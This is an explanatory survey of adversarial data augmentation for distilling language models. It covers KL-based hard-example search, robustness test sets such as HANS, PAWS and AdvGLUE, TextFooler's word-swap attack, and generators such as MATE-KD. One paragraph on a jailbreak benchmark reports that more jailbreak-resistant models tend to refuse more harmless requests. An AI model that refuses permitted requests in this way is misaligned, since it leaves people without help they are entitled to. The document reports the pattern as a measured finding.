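# Adversarial data augmentation for distilling language models, and whether generated hard examples make the student more robust

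## Distillation, adversarial examples and robustness

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. It is usually used because large language models are slow and expensive to run, and a student a fraction of the size can often keep most of the teacher's accuracy on a given task. Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil described an early version in 2006, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and standard form.

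Adversarial data augmentation extends this recipe by also training the student on new inputs that another model writes, or a search picks out, because the student handles them badly. This is meant to make the student more robust, so that it keeps working on inputs that don't resemble its training data. It isn't obvious that this happens. Even when it does, the difficulty of the new inputs may not be the reason, since easier extra data might have done the same.

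Most of the experiments use three classification tasks. In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. In sentiment classification, it labels text, typically film reviews, as positive or negative. Newer work uses instruction following, where the model writes a free-form reply to a request.

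### What the student copies

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per possible answer, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution without changing the order of the answers. For example, if a teacher's two logits differ by 2.2, its probabilities are about (0.9, 0.1) at $T=1$ and about (0.75, 0.25) at $T=2$.

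These probabilities are called soft labels when the student is trained to match them. An ordinary label gives only one answer, but a soft label also includes the probabilities the teacher assigns to the wrong answers. These can show that one handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3 while another looks more like a 7. This extra information can make the student much more accurate. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors on a standard collection of handwritten digits and a smaller one that made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels.

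The usual loss combines both kinds of target. In the notation of Rashid, Lioutas and Rezagholizadeh (2021), in *MATE-KD*, lightly adapted, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{\text{student}}\big) + \lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_T^{\text{student}}\big)$$

The cross-entropy term CE is small when the student gives high probability to the correct label $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is small when student and teacher give similar probabilities, both softened at temperature $T$. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Plain distillation minimises this loss on the original training inputs only.

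The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly fixed when the temperature changes. The gradient of the KL term with respect to a student logit is the gap between the two softened probabilities, divided by $T$. At high temperature that gap also shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, because softening pushes all the probabilities together. The gradient therefore falls off as $1/T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ cancels this.

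For a model that writes text, the "answers" are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary, and the KL term applies at every token. The teacher and student therefore need to share a vocabulary. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) points out that when they don't, the student trains on the teacher's written text instead of its soft labels.

### Disagreement and hard examples

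The KL term also gives a way to look for the student's weak spots. For one input, the disagreement between teacher and student is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \ln \frac{p_i^{\text{teacher}}}{p_i^{\text{student}}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives each of two film reviews probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for positive and negative. If the student gives the first review (0.6, 0.4), their disagreement is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4) \approx 0.23$. If it gives the second (0.2, 0.8), the disagreement is about 1.15, five times as much, so the second review is the hard example. Finding it doesn't require knowing the correct sentiment, so the search can use unlabelled text, including machine-generated text.

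Disagreement in this sense measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities are, not whether they choose different answers. A teacher at (0.99, 0.01) and a student at (0.7, 0.3) choose the same answer, with a KL of about 0.31. The KL is only 0.02 for a teacher at (0.55, 0.45) and a student at (0.45, 0.55), although they choose opposite answers. A search for high KL will therefore select the first case over the second.

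### Adversarial training

An adversarial example, in the original sense from image recognition, is an input almost indistinguishable from a natural one that a network nevertheless classifies wrongly. Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

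Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of changes an attacker may make, such as shifting each pixel by at most a small amount. The inner step holds the network fixed and searches for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most. In practice, it takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, returning to $\mathcal{S}$ after any step that leaves it. The outer step then trains the network on the altered input with its original label, and the two steps repeat.

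A low value of the whole expression is a real guarantee, but only against changes inside $\mathcal{S}$. It is silent about a photograph from a different camera. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes considerably more network capacity than classifying clean images does, which is awkward news for distillation, where the student is small on purpose. (Theirs is a result about images, and about attacks; whether it carries over to text is a separate matter.)

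The distillation version keeps the two steps and swaps the loss. The inner step looks for an input $x'$ near $x$ that maximises the disagreement between a fixed teacher and the current student, and the outer step trains the student to reduce it:

$$\min_{\text{student}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\,\text{near}\,x} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(x')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(x')\big)\Big]$$

"Near" is much harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but replacing "good" with "dull" has no equally small version. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) explain in their survey, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, that because words are discrete, the gradient that guides an image attack does not lead directly to a new sentence. Readers will also notice a swapped word, whereas changes to an image can be too small to see, so text attacks are usually designed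 to preserve the meaning instead.

Adversarial rewrites often change the correct label, and changing one word can be enough. The generator in *MATE-KD* turned a training review's "surprisingly faithful remake" into a "surprisingly terrible remake". Keeping the old label would teach the student that the second phrase is a compliment. Wang and colleagues cite work that found the same problem in a significant share of the examples from existing text-perturbation methods, all of which assumed that the label stayed the same. In distillation, the teacher can label the new sentence from scratch, so Rashid and colleagues argue that the rewrite need not preserve the original label, but the accuracy of the new label then depends entirely on the teacher.

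### Three things called robustness

Wang and colleagues define robustness, in its most general form, as accuracy on test data from a distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ that differs from the training distribution $\mathcal{D}$. This definition is broad because it does not specify where $\mathcal{D}'$ comes from.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that comes from a different source, or follows a different pattern, than the training data. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews might be tested on product reviews. It is easy to tell whether test data is OOD when the student trains on one known dataset, but harder for large generative models. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) ruled out the GLUE datasets, a standard suite of English language tasks, as an OOD test for ChatGPT because the model may have trained on all of them.

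Attack robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, for example by swapping in synonyms or misspelling words. The alterations should not change the correct answer.

Robustness can also mean that a model still refuses a harmful request when a user disguises it with role play or a cipher (a "jailbreak"). The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures robustness in this sense. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a test but would be useless. Across more than 120 models, Deniz and colleagues found that those more resistant to jailbreaks tended to score lower on answering harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39).

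Success at refusal is clearly separate from attack robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. The testing platform of Deniz and colleagues scores all three out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude-4.5 scored similarly on attack robustness (62.6 and 61.6) and OOD robustness (86.9 and 88.1), but very differently on jailbreaks (51.4 and 98.5).

There is more disagreement about how closely attack robustness and OOD robustness are related. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats an attack as a subtle distribution shift, so that one framework covers both. In support of that view, the two scores correlate at 0.75 across models on the same platform, but that figure probably overstates the link. The platform's OOD test rewrites sentiment sentences in Shakespearean or biblical style, or adds typos, so both scores come from altered benchmark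 text. The models also range from under a billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, and greater general ability will raise both scores. A correlation across such varied models is therefore weak evidence about whether a method that raises one score in a given model will raise the other.

Experiments that test how an intervention affects both adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness are more relevant, and their results are mixed. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested a prompting procedure designed to defend against attacks, in which the model inspects and cleans its input before answering. On Llama-2-13b, the procedure cut accuracy under attack from 77% to 58% but raised accuracy on product reviews, the out-of-distribution test, from 76% to 81%. On Mixtral, both rose. The study shows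 that the two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions, but it can't establish a general pattern because it is small (two benchmarks of each kind, one of them a sample of 300 reviews) and involves no training.

Older work gives similar reasons for caution. In question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) reports that the robustness interventions available at the time did not make models more robust to a change of dataset. For images, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that resistance to small perturbations does not improve accuracy on some natural-shift benchmarks, but that adversarially trained networks seem to do better on many other shifts, such as common image corruptions.

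Distillation can itself damage robustness before anyone adds a single adversarial example. Deniz and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Attack robustness fell from 56.9 to 2.6 and the OOD score from 79.4 to 10.0, while jailbreak resistance slipped only from 55.4 to 43.9. They blame training that used only the teacher's text and never corrected the student on its own output. The size of the collapse deserves some suspicion, because the tests cut replies off at 2,048 tokens and students of this kind tend to reason at length before answering. Some of the failures may simply be unfinished answers. (Another R1 student, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on attack robustness on the same platform, so truncation may not be the whole story either.)

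### The argument for hard examples

The case for adversarial augmentation in distillation has four premises:

1. The training data covers only part of the teacher's behaviour.
2. The student errs where it has not seen that behaviour.
3. Inputs with high disagreement lie in those places.
4. The teacher is right there.

If all four hold, training on the teacher's outputs for such inputs should improve the student where it is weakest. Rashid and colleagues make a version of this argument, suggesting that adversarial inputs probe parts of the teacher's distribution that the training data does not span. Strictly, it follows only that the student ends up closer to its teacher on the inputs the search found. Whether it also does better on a particular OOD test depends on whether those inputs have anything in common with the test.

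The claim about coverage is hard to dispute, because a teacher assigns probabilities to any string of words, while a dataset contains only thousands or millions of strings.

Students do not always err on kinds of input they have not seen, because soft labels on familiar inputs can teach them about unfamiliar ones. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student, leaving it with the teacher's soft labels for the other nine digits. The student still got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right, and 98.6% of them after a single correction to its bias against answering "3". The small probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits were apparently enough. Digits are much simpler than language, so we should not expect a result this strong for sentence pairs, but the experiment does make plain distillation a stronger competitor than the argument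 about unseen inputs assumes.

High disagreement between teacher and student is a reasonable sign of trouble, but it can also occur where both already choose the same answer, as in the example above, or on text that no one would write. For example, one rewritten review in *MATE-KD* contains "Federal appeals punished me", where the original had a comedy "that appeals to me". Learning to match the teacher on that sentence may not teach the student anything about film reviews.

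The most questionable assumption is that the teacher is right. A high KL divergence shows that the two models disagree but not which one is wrong, so a generator can maximise it just as well by finding inputs that the teacher gets wrong as by finding inputs that the student gets wrong. The teacher is more likely to be wrong on text that is further from the original data. Rashid and colleagues mask only about 30% of the tokens in each sentence, partly because text written from scratch would more often make the student copy the teacher on kinds of input the teacher never trained on. When the teacher is wrong, the loss still trains the student to match it, and this effect tends to be strongest where the two models disagree most.

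## How student robustness is tested

Researchers should choose the test before they generate any data, because data that resembles a known test can raise the score without making the student more robust in general. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on MNLI, which has 392,702 sentence pairs for natural language inference. BERT did very badly on HANS, a test they had generated from templates to expose a shortcut, but did very well after they added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to its training data. Some of this improvement was pattern matching. When the only passive sentences in the added data were ones whose answer was not "entailment", BERT got 0% of the passives whose answer was "entailment" right.

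A milder version of this can happen whenever a generator's designers know the test. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, had a language model write 4,695 pairs to counter the shortcut that HANS measures. This aim is legitimate and they state it openly, but the HANS score then mostly shows how well the targeting worked. Supporting a claim of general robustness requires a second test that the generated data was not designed to target.

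### Five test sets and the scores to beat

HANS tests for a shortcut that models can learn from MNLI, which is to answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence of a pair uses only words from the first. That answer is right for 2,158 of the MNLI training pairs with this overlap and wrong for 261. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of three versions of the shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. In one pair where the shortcut fails, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

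Half of the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS are entailments, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Random guessing also scores 50%, even among MNLI's three labels, because "contradiction" and "neutral" count as one answer. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of the pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, on HANS. The models were nearly always right on the half of the examples where the shortcut works, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% on the half where it fails. An overall score a little above 50% usually hides this difference, so reporting the two halves separately is much more informative.

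Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) applied the same idea to paraphrase detection in *PAWS*. For its QQP part, they started from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset of about 400,000 question pairs. They tagged each word in a question by part of speech, then used a search guided by a language model to reorder the words, keeping only results that read naturally. Annotators corrected the new questions, and five people judged whether the questions in each pair were paraphrases. The experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", which are not paraphrases.

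Only 31.3% of these pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "no" scores 68.7%, and a coin flip scores 50%. The 31.3% is for all 12,665 pairs, and the share may differ slightly among the 677 used for evaluation. The following models all score lower than both the program and the coin flip. In the table of Zhang and colleagues, models trained on QQP alone score from 29.0% to 38.9%. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 32.2% for a BERT model that scored 91.3% on QQP. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) reports 43.3% for a large teacher and 34.8% for a small student.

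The student and teacher score so low because they answer "yes" (paraphrase) for almost every pair. Li and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases found. The student's 34.8% accuracy and 44.1% F1 together imply that correct "yes" answers make up about 26% of all pairs and correct "no" answers about 9%. The student therefore recognised only about 13% of the non-paraphrases. By the same calculation, the teacher recognised about 24%.

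A gain of two points on PAWS is hard to interpret. A student could get it without learning anything about word order by switching a random 5% of its answers from "yes" to "no", since about 70% of those switches would happen to be correct. Two points is also only 14 of the 677 pairs, and the standard error of a single score near 35% is 1.8 points.

Separate accuracies for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would reveal such a shift. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports both for BERT as PAWS examples are added to its training data. Accuracy on non-paraphrases rises while accuracy on paraphrases slowly falls. With 2,500 PAWS examples in training, the overall score was 71.6%, barely above that of always answering "no". Another option is the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how the model ranks the pairs, not on its threshold for answering "yes". Zhang and colleagues report 35.1%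 for BERT trained on QQP, only slightly above the 31% or so that a random ranking would get.

SNLI-hard is a subset of the test data for SNLI, an older inference dataset built from photo captions. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair and left clues to the answer in their wording, so a classifier that never sees the first sentence can still beat chance. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2018) kept the test pairs that such a classifier got wrong. In an invented example, "The street is empty" is followed by "Nobody is in the street". The word "nobody" usually signals a contradiction, but here the answer is entailment. Random guessing among the three labels scores 33%. Always choosing the most common label scores at least that, but the exact figure has to be calculated from the label counts in SNLI-hard, because removing pairs with useful clues can make the labels less balanced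 than in the original test set.

MNLI-mismatched is a validation set that keeps MNLI's task but takes its text from five genres absent from the training data. Its sentence pairs have the same form as those in the training set, such as "okay well i live in Carrollton" followed by "I have a house in Carrollton" (neutral). Crowdworkers wrote one sentence for each label, so the classes are nearly equal in size, and always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. The shift in genre is mild for a student trained on MNLI and larger for one trained on SNLI. Stacey and Rei, who trained their students on SNLI, generated extra data for four of the genres in the companion set, MNLI-matched, and held out MNLI-mismatched to see whether any gain carried over to other genres.

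IMDB is a collection of full-length film reviews, half positive and half negative, so both baselines are 50%. It serves as a test of distribution shift when the student was trained on SST-2, which contains single sentences and phrases from film reviews. A typical hard case is a review that praises the acting for several paragraphs and then condemns the film. This is probably the mildest of the five tests, because the subject and labels stay the same and only the length and style change.

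| Test set | Usual training data | Random guessing | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | MNLI | 50% | 50% |
| PAWS (QQP part) | QQP | 50% | about 69% |
| SNLI-hard | SNLI | 33% | at least 33% |
| MNLI-mismatched | MNLI or SNLI | 33% | about 35% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 50% | 50% |

### The gap between teacher and student

Small models trail large ones by much more on some of these tests than on ordinary validation data. Li and colleagues compared RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, with DistilRoBERTa, which has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. On MNLI, the large model scored 90.2% and the small one 83.8%, a gap of 6.4 points. (Another table in the same paper gives the small model 81.9%.) On HANS, they scored 78.2% and 58.6%, a gap of 19.6 points.

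The gap is probably even wider on examples where the shortcut fails. If both models get about 98% of the entailment half right, as BERT does on average, then the teacher gets about 58% of the other half right and the student about 19%.

DistilRoBERTa was distilled only as a general language model. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned it on MNLI's ordinary labels, so it was never trained to copy RoBERTa-large's answers on the task. But the gap also appears after plain distillation. Stacey and Rei used SNLI to distill BERT into a TinyBERT student with 4.4 million parameters. The student trailed its teacher by 10 points on the SNLI test set (80.3% against 90.6%), by 20 on SNLI-hard (60.0% against 80.3%) and by 17 on MNLI-mismatched (57.7% against 75.0%).

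In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied the robustness gap between smaller models and BERT-base most directly. They fine-tuned BERT-base and several 66-million-parameter models with the same learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data), averaging three runs of each. DistilBERT scored 1.9 points below BERT-base on MNLI (82.3% against 84.2%) and 8.6 points below it on HANS (51.2% against 59.8%). On the QQP part of PAWS the two scored almost the same (34.6% against 34.7%) because BERT-base was already failing there, and a teacher that relies on the same shortcut as its student can do little to help the student avoid it.

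They also compared distilled models with 6-layer models made without distillation and concluded that the compression process itself contributes to the loss of robustness. Their results support this only weakly. On HANS, where the baseline is 50%, two distilled models scored 51.2% and 51.4%, a truncated BERT scored 51.6%, and a small model pre-trained from scratch scored 52.2%. All four scores are so close to the baseline that the test can barely distinguish between the models.

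The proposed cause is that compressed models overfit to easy training examples, which a shortcut can solve, and generalise poorly to hard ones. Most of the direct evidence comes not from distillation but from pruning, which compresses a trained network by removing weights. With 40% of the weights removed, accuracy on MNLI was 16.1 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and with 85% removed, the difference was 22.7 points.

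Their remedy gives some indirect support for the same explanation in distillation. They estimated each training example's difficulty from how much its loss varied across five pruned versions of BERT-base. They then raised the teacher's probabilities for each example to a power $d$ and rescaled them to sum to 1, with $d=1$ for the hardest example and a lower value for easier ones. This has the same effect as giving each example its own temperature of $1/d$, and it means training pushes the student less strongly toward high confidence on examples that a shortcut can solve.

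MiniLM, a distilled model, scored 51.4% on HANS after ordinary fine-tuning, 53.7% after plain distillation on the task, and 57.8% with the softened labels. It scored 55.7% when Du and colleagues instead gave extra weight to the training examples that BERT-base had misclassified. None of these methods adds new sentences, so adversarial augmentation must score higher than they do to justify using a generator.

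### Attack tests

The usual attack in distillation research is TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a given model and input, it works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's output changes. The words that change it most are the important ones.
2. For the most important word, it collects likely synonyms, meaning words whose vectors point in nearly the same direction in a table of word meanings.
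3. It tries the synonyms that fit the grammar and keep the sentence close to the original meaning. If one changes the model's answer, the attack has succeeded.
4. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer and moves on to the next word.

Li and colleagues changed at most 15% of the tokens. The altered sentences are not always good English. For example, one reads "I truely think the past situation shown history repeats itself".

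Because the model's own outputs guide the attack, two models attacked separately face different sentences. If one keeps 40% accuracy and the other 45%, the second may be more robust, or the search may have found weaker sentences for it. A model's confidence can also affect the search. If its probabilities hardly change until the answer flips, steps 1 and 4 have little information to guide the search, and the model may look robust for that reason alone.

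To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues built a pooled test set. They attacked every model and scored each altered input by the cosine similarity between the attacked model's internal representations of the original and altered text. They discarded inputs that scored 0.5 or below, where the meaning had probably changed, and those above 0.99, where almost nothing had changed. They then pooled the best-scoring inputs from each model, 1,000 for the larger datasets and 200 for the smaller ones, and tested every model on the whole pool. Adding or removing a model changes the pool, so scores from different pools are not comparable.

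The resulting tests are uneven. BERT-base scored 84.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs and 89.8% on the pooled attack set, so the "attacked" data was easier than the original, probably because the filter chose the most similar inputs, which favours changes that barely affect the model. In the pool for the RoBERTa models, RoBERTa-large fell to 37.0% on MNLI and DistilRoBERTa to 36.6%, both close to random guessing, although they kept 94.2% and 90.8% on QNLI, another inference task. Two models of such different strength should not fall to nearly the same score on only one dataset, so this looks more like a fault in the MNLI part of the test than a successful attack. Small differences between students there mean very little.

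AdvGLUE adds human checking of the attacked examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Adversarial GLUE*, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks. The changes ranged from synonyms and typing errors ("hu ge" for "huge") to rewritten syntax and irrelevant additions such as a random web address. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble, kept only the examples that fooled all three, and had people label them. About 90% of the attack outputs had changed the meaning or also misled the annotators, which is a serious problem for any automatic attack test without human checking. The final set has 4,978 items and stays the same from one paper to the next.

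AdvGLUE's automatically generated examples were selected because BERT and RoBERTa failed on them, so students derived from those two models may look worse than students from another family. Some parts of AdvGLUE are also small. The paraphrase task has only 422 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

### Variation between training runs

The same training recipe can produce very different HANS scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where word overlap points to the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that only swap subject and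 object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

Those overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so the overall score varies less. Its standard deviation is about 2 points if the six parts of HANS vary independently and about 3 if they vary together, based on the standard deviations McCoy, Min and Linzen give for each part. With three runs per method, the difference between two methods' averages then has a standard error of roughly 1.7 to 2.6 points. The 8.6-point gap between BERT-base and DistilBERT is therefore real, but MiniLM's 2.3-point gain from plain distillation could be chance. These estimates are rough because students near the 50% baseline may vary less than BERT.

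An average can also hide two groups of models. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used syntax and those that relied on word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss surface, which are regions of good solutions with worse ones in between. With only three runs, the average depends heavily on how many land in each basin, so it helps to publish the result of every run.

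Ordinary test scores also vary between training runs when the dataset is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. Teachers are usually large models, and most distillation experiments train a single teacher and vary only the student, so random variation in the teacher's training affects every student's score.

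### Controls

An experiment first needs to compare the augmented student with one trained by plain distillation. In Stacey and Rei's experiments, TinyBERT scored 57.0% on SNLI-hard after fine-tuning on labels and 60.0% after plain distillation. Comparing an augmented student only with the fine-tuned one would mean counting this three-point gain as an effect of augmentation. Li and colleagues include plain distillation in their GLUE results but leave it out of their HANS and PAWS comparison.

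The second is the same amount of non-adversarial data, labelled by the same teacher. Ideally it comes from the same generator without the training to produce disagreement, so that only difficulty differs. Extra data can help even without a search for hard examples. Stacey and Rei's generator produced 47,955 pairs in the style of chosen genres, and training on the teacher's soft labels for them raised TinyBERT from 57.7% to 59.9% on MNLI-mismatched.

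Comparisons should also match compute. Adversarial augmentation usually gives the student an original and an altered input at every step, and training the generator takes additional compute. Plain distillation should therefore get the same number of student updates and, preferably, a run with the same total compute. Otherwise, longer training could explain a gain, since Du and colleagues note that training for more epochs can itself improve OOD accuracy. Li and colleagues trained their own method on MNLI for 40 epochs in two phases and ran competing methods with the settings from those methods' original papers, which does not guarantee equal training.

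Each method also needs runs with several seeds, and reports should include both the mean and the spread. Stacey and Rei used ten seeds and tested their differences for statistical significance. For HANS, by the estimate above, ten runs per method would reduce the standard error of a difference to about 1 to 1.4 points. Repeating the experiment with a second teacher would show whether the result depends on the first.

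Researchers should not use the OOD test to choose the generator's settings, the data mix or when to stop training. This is most tempting with HANS and the QQP part of PAWS, which have no separate validation and test portions. Du and colleagues avoided it by splitting the ordinary validation data into easy and hard examples and tuning on the difference between the two.

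## Training a generator to write hard examples

Adversarial generators were first used in distillation to copy image models whose training data was unavailable. Owners often release a trained model but withhold its data because of privacy or size. *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) trains a generator to turn random noise into images for which the teacher's and student's outputs differ. Micaelli and Storkey published a closely related method the same year.

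Fang and colleagues call an image a hard sample if the mean absolute difference between the teacher's and student's outputs is relatively large. They reason that a student is a perfect copy if it matches the teacher on every possible input, which nobody can check. But the average difference on hard samples is larger than the average over all inputs, so if the first is close to zero, the second must be too. Samples stop being hard once the student has learned them, so the generator has to keep finding new ones. If it misses a whole region of inputs, the average on hard samples no longer bounds the average over all inputs.

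Training alternates between five student updates that reduce the difference between student and teacher and one generator update that increases it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher scored 95.5%. A student distilled on the original photographs scored 93.9%, one distilled only on generated images scored 93.3%, and one distilled on unrelated photographs of city streets scored 44.5%. People can't recognise anything in the generated images, so hard examples evidently don't have to look real to be useful, at least for pictures.

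Two of their practical findings are relevant to text. They avoided the KL divergence because its gradient fades as the student catches up with the teacher, leaving the generator without a training signal. The absolute difference between the two models' outputs doesn't have this problem. They also found that if the student learned too slowly, the generator drifted toward "abnormal" images on which the two models disagreed extremely, and training became unstable. To prevent this, they maximised $\log(\text{difference}+1)$ instead, so that the generator gains less from increasing a difference that is already large. They recommend the logarithm for labelling every pixel of an image, and the absolute difference itself for ordinary classification.

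### First attempts with text

In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), Rashid, Lioutas and colleagues distilled BERT-large (340 million parameters) into a student with 11 million parameters, using none of the task's own data. They built substitute examples from Wikipedia. For natural language inference, they paired a random sentence with either a slightly altered copy of itself or another random sentence. A generator then added examples by turning random vectors into sequences of tokens.

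To keep this generator's output close to the Wikipedia text, they trained it to imitate that text before the adversarial phase. During that phase, its loss rewarded disagreement between teacher and student but penalised distance from the Wikipedia text.

On MNLI, the student scored 62.5% with the Wikipedia pairs alone and 65.1% with generated pairs added. (A student of the same size trained on MNLI itself scored 75.5%.) Some of the gain came from having more data. When generated pairs replaced half of the Wikipedia pairs and the total stayed the same, the student scored 63.8%. Across the six tasks, the gain from this replacement ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 points and averaged 0.9.

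Without the two precautions, the generator produced only repeated, frequent tokens, and MNLI accuracy fell to 56.3%, well below the score with no generator. With them, the output was varied but still nonsensical, such as "however in and was entertainment service asked of their rebellious".

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Data-Free Distillation for Text Classification*, optimised embeddings, the vectors that a language model converts tokens into, instead of generating text. They adjusted these vectors until the teacher assigned them to a chosen class, then made them harder by increasing the student's error when it had to predict a hidden vector from its neighbours. They measured difficulty by this prediction error rather than by disagreement with the teacher.

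Nearly all of the student's improvement on AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, came from making the training inputs resemble the teacher's usual inputs, and very little came from making them harder. A student trained on random vectors scored 25.1%, which is chance. Steering the vectors toward a class raised this to 44.2%. Adding the usual start and end markers, varying the length and choosing a better spread for the initial random values raised it to 87.4%. Making the examples harder added only 0.8 points, for a final score of 88.2%.

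Ma and colleagues also adapted Micaelli and Storkey's generator to produce embeddings. The generator beat random words on two tasks but did worse on DBPedia, which has 14 topics. They blame its architecture, which picks up local patterns in images but not word order in sentences.

### One cycle of MATE-KD

MATE-KD, which Rashid and colleagues published in 2021, starts from real training examples instead of noise. One cycle works as follows:

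1. The procedure masks each token of a training example with a probability of 30%. In a 20-token review, this blanks out about six tokens.
2. The generator fills the blanks. It is a masked language model, meaning one pre-trained to guess missing words.
3. Teacher and student both read the altered text, and the procedure computes the KL divergence between their answers.
4. A gradient step changes the generator's parameters to raise this divergence, while teacher and student stay fixed.
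5. After 10 generator steps, the generator stays fixed and the student trains for 100 steps on original and altered text.

If $x^m$ is the masked example and $G_\phi$ a generator with parameters $\phi$, steps 2 to 4 maximise

$$\max_\phi\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(x')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(x')\big), \qquad x' = G_\phi(x^m)$$

The student then minimises a loss with three equal parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac13\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, p^{\text{student}}(x)\big) + \tfrac13\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(x) + \tfrac13\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}(x')\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

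Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the usual distillation term on the original text, including its factor $T^2$. The correct label $y$ is used only with the original text, since the altered text may have a different one.

MATE-KD's search is looser than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which looks for the worst change to each image separately. MATE-KD trains a single generator to make replacements that tend to cause disagreement between the teacher and the student, and it doesn't check whether any particular sentence is hard. The generator also stays fixed for 100 student updates, so the sentences it produces late in that period may target weaknesses the student no longer has.

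Rashid and colleagues give three reasons for masking only part of the text. A sentence that keeps most of its words is more realistic than one written from scratch by a generator trained only to cause disagreement. It is also less likely to fall outside the kinds of text the teacher was trained on. Finally, adversarial training needs a limit on how much the text changes, and the masking rate provides one. However, the masking rate limits only the number of words changed, so the meaning can still change a lot.

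### Passing a gradient through a choice of words

Step 4 requires knowing how a small change in the generator's parameters would affect the disagreement. Usually such a change leaves the chosen word unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally it switches the word, and at that point the gradient is undefined. In both cases, the gradient doesn't show how to update the generator.

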